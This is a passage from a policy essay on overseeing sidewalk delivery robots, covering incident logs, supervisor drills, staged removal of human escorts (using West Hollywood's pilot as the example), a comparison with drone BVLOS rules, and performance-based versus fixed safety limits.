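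According to WBEZ, two Chicago departments review monthly reports from both companies. Josh Robertson, who organised the petition against the robots, wants the city to publish its findings on safety and accessibility. His website had collected over 350 incident reports by 8 December 2025 (Axios, *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*, 2025).

Those reports come from people who sought out a petition against robots, and nobody has verified them all. Detailed logs would let the city check them. If a resident reports that a robot blocked a ramp at 6:10 p.m., the log should record a stop at that place and time, and it would show whether a supervisor noticed. If there is no such entry, either the resident was mistaken or the robot had not detected that it was in the way.

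These records are cheap to store, but a city would need staff to read them. If 100 robots each called for help every half hour over a 12-hour day, the city would receive 2,400 entries daily. Officials could check a random sample and every entry that matched a complaint. They would also need a definition of a near miss that did not depend on the company's opinion, such as hard braking within a metre of a person.

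Companies may resist because the logs would reveal how well their software works. Los Angeles treats data about individual robots as confidential and exempts it from public records requests. That protects trade secrets and customers' privacy, but it means residents must trust the city to examine the data. Publishing monthly totals would reveal much less. According to Next City, sidewalk-robot companies have been more willing than driverless-car companies to share data with cities, so they may resist less than driverless-car companies have.

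### Drills

Logs record how supervisors handle the alerts they receive, but not what they miss. A drill can test that directly. The company, or preferably an inspector, stages a failure that triggers no alert and times how long the supervisor takes to notice it. They could park a robot on a closed-off curb ramp with its alerts disabled or, without putting anyone at risk, play a recording of a near miss on the supervisor's screen as though it were live. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert images of fictitious weapons among the real bags.

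Drills also make the job less monotonous. Supervisors who expect one or two staged failures every shift have more reason to keep watching the robots than supervisors who only have to click a box every few minutes.

If supervisors notice all the failures in 60 drills, they probably miss less than 5 percent of such failures overall, by the same rule of thumb used for Monarch's hours without an accident (3 ÷ 60). Twenty supervisors doing one drill a week each would complete 60 drills in three weeks. Waiting for 60 real failures that trigger no alert could take years, and some of those failures would hurt people.

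Drill results should count against the company's staffing, not against the supervisor on shift. If a supervisor with 30 feeds misses a parked robot, the most likely remedy is to assign fewer feeds. Staff will also warn each other about upcoming drills if managers discipline people for failing them.

Washington, D.C., already has a similar requirement. According to the District Department of Transportation, a company's robots must pass a field test of how they behave around pedestrians with disabilities before the company can get a permit. Because this tests the robot before deployment, it would not reveal a supervisor who later stopped paying attention.

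### Withdrawing the escort

West Hollywood shows how a city can remove escorts too quickly. Its first pilot began in December 2020 with three robots, each accompanied by a "chaperone". The pilot stopped after two months when Uber bought Postmates, which ran the robots, and resumed for a month under Serve in August 2021. In those three months, the robots made 569 deliveries and covered 476 miles without a reported incident. City staff concluded that the robots could travel alone, and the transportation commission agreed in a 6–0 vote.

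There were no incidents in the trial's 569 deliveries, but the true rate could still have been one in 190. At that rate, the 31,000 deliveries the programme had logged by early 2024 would have included more than 160 incidents. WEHOonline (2024) reports that city staff knew of none and had received only seven complaints. The decision therefore seems to have turned out reasonably well at first, provided that people reported what happened. But the trial could not have shown this in advance, especially as every robot had somebody beside it. The Waymo collision and Mark Chaney's scooter accident, both in West Hollywood, came later.

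The city also changed too many things at once. When it dropped the chaperones, it also raised the limit from three robots to 40, extended their hours to 10 p.m. and invited other companies to take part. If incidents had risen, nobody could have told which change was responsible.

A staged withdrawal of escorts would change one thing at a time. At first, each robot would have an escort who carried a stop control and recorded every intervention. Those records matter more than the absence of accidents, because the escorts may have prevented them. Once interventions became rare, one escort could supervise several robots on the same few streets, and later a field crew could replace the escort.

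Washington limits fleet size in stages. In its first three months, each company may run up to 25 robots in zones of up to one square mile, and it may expand afterward if it has met the permit's terms. The same method would work for escorts, and confining the robots to a small area would also keep crews close to them.

Someone other than the manufacturer should decide when the next stage begins. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, Monarch's petition would have had the manufacturer certify its own testing and its technology's compliance with each stage's requirements. The company would have been judging evidence when it had a reason to want favorable results.

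### What drone law asks for in exchange

Drone operators in the United States have needed a waiver or exemption to fly beyond visual line of sight, according to *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed replacing this case-by-case system with a general rule. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explains that the rule would let companies with an FAA permit or certificate fly drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, up to 400 feet above the ground.

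In return, companies would have to meet detailed requirements. FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025) lists rules on how manufacturers build drones, how drones stay clear of other aircraft, who is responsible for a flight, and what companies must record and report. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported shortly before that date that the White House's regulatory office had had the rule since July and was still reviewing it.

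The proposal would let a company supervise from a distance only if it adopts other safeguards. Most sidewalk-robot statutes permit remote supervision from the start and require little beyond brakes, lights and insurance. A sidewalk robot does not need every safeguard that a drone does, since it can usually stop where it is with no risk of falling on people, but the same principle would suit it. A state could allow remote supervision once a company had shown that its robots stop safely without a connection and kept logs that an inspector could read.

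### Would fixed numbers freeze the technology?

Companies fear that rules written for today's robots will outlast them. For example, Santa Monica defines a personal delivery device as one whose human operator is "actively and physically controlling the movements". This definition covers Coco's remotely driven robots but apparently not its newer model, which the company says drives itself, even if that model is safer. A fixed ratio of one supervisor to three robots could become just as outdated.

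Farm-technology companies say much the same about approval procedures. Agri-Pulse reports that Karen Carte of Agtonomy, which makes a driverless platform for farm vehicles, warned California's standards board that most of its staff's options would add delays out of step with the technology. Michael Miiller, the winegrape growers' representative, expected hundreds of applications to overwhelm Cal/OSHA.

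US transport officials took this worry seriously for drones. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the drone rule took longer because the secretary wanted a full discussion about "locking ourselves into technology", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The department describes its proposal as "performance-based", meaning that it sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. For delivery robots, such a rule might require a company to clear 95 percent of blocked ramps within ten minutes. The company could do so with more supervisors, better software or a local crew.

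Performance targets address most of the objection, but they don't work for rare harms. To show with 95 percent confidence that its robots injure people in fewer than one in 100,000 deliveries, a company would need 300,000 deliveries without an injury. At the pace Serve reported in Glendale, that would take more than 20 years. Targets have to cover events that happen often enough to measure, such as slow responses, blocked ramps and missed drills. For injuries, a fixed speed limit is simpler and works from the first day.

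Companies also want certainty. Keller Cliffton, who runs the drone delivery company Zipline, said at the same industry event where Meachum spoke that investors need to know what the regulatory environment will be. Companies may prefer a fixed number they can design for over a vague target.

A regulator can set numerical limits and revise them as evidence comes in. In 2021, Los Angeles reserved the right to change its robots' speed limits based on collision and injury data. Such revisions require the regulator to review the data, however. According to a council motion of September 2025, the city had not reassessed the programme's results since adopting it (Los Angeles City Council (2025)). LAist reports that the council expects its transportation department's assessment later in 2026.
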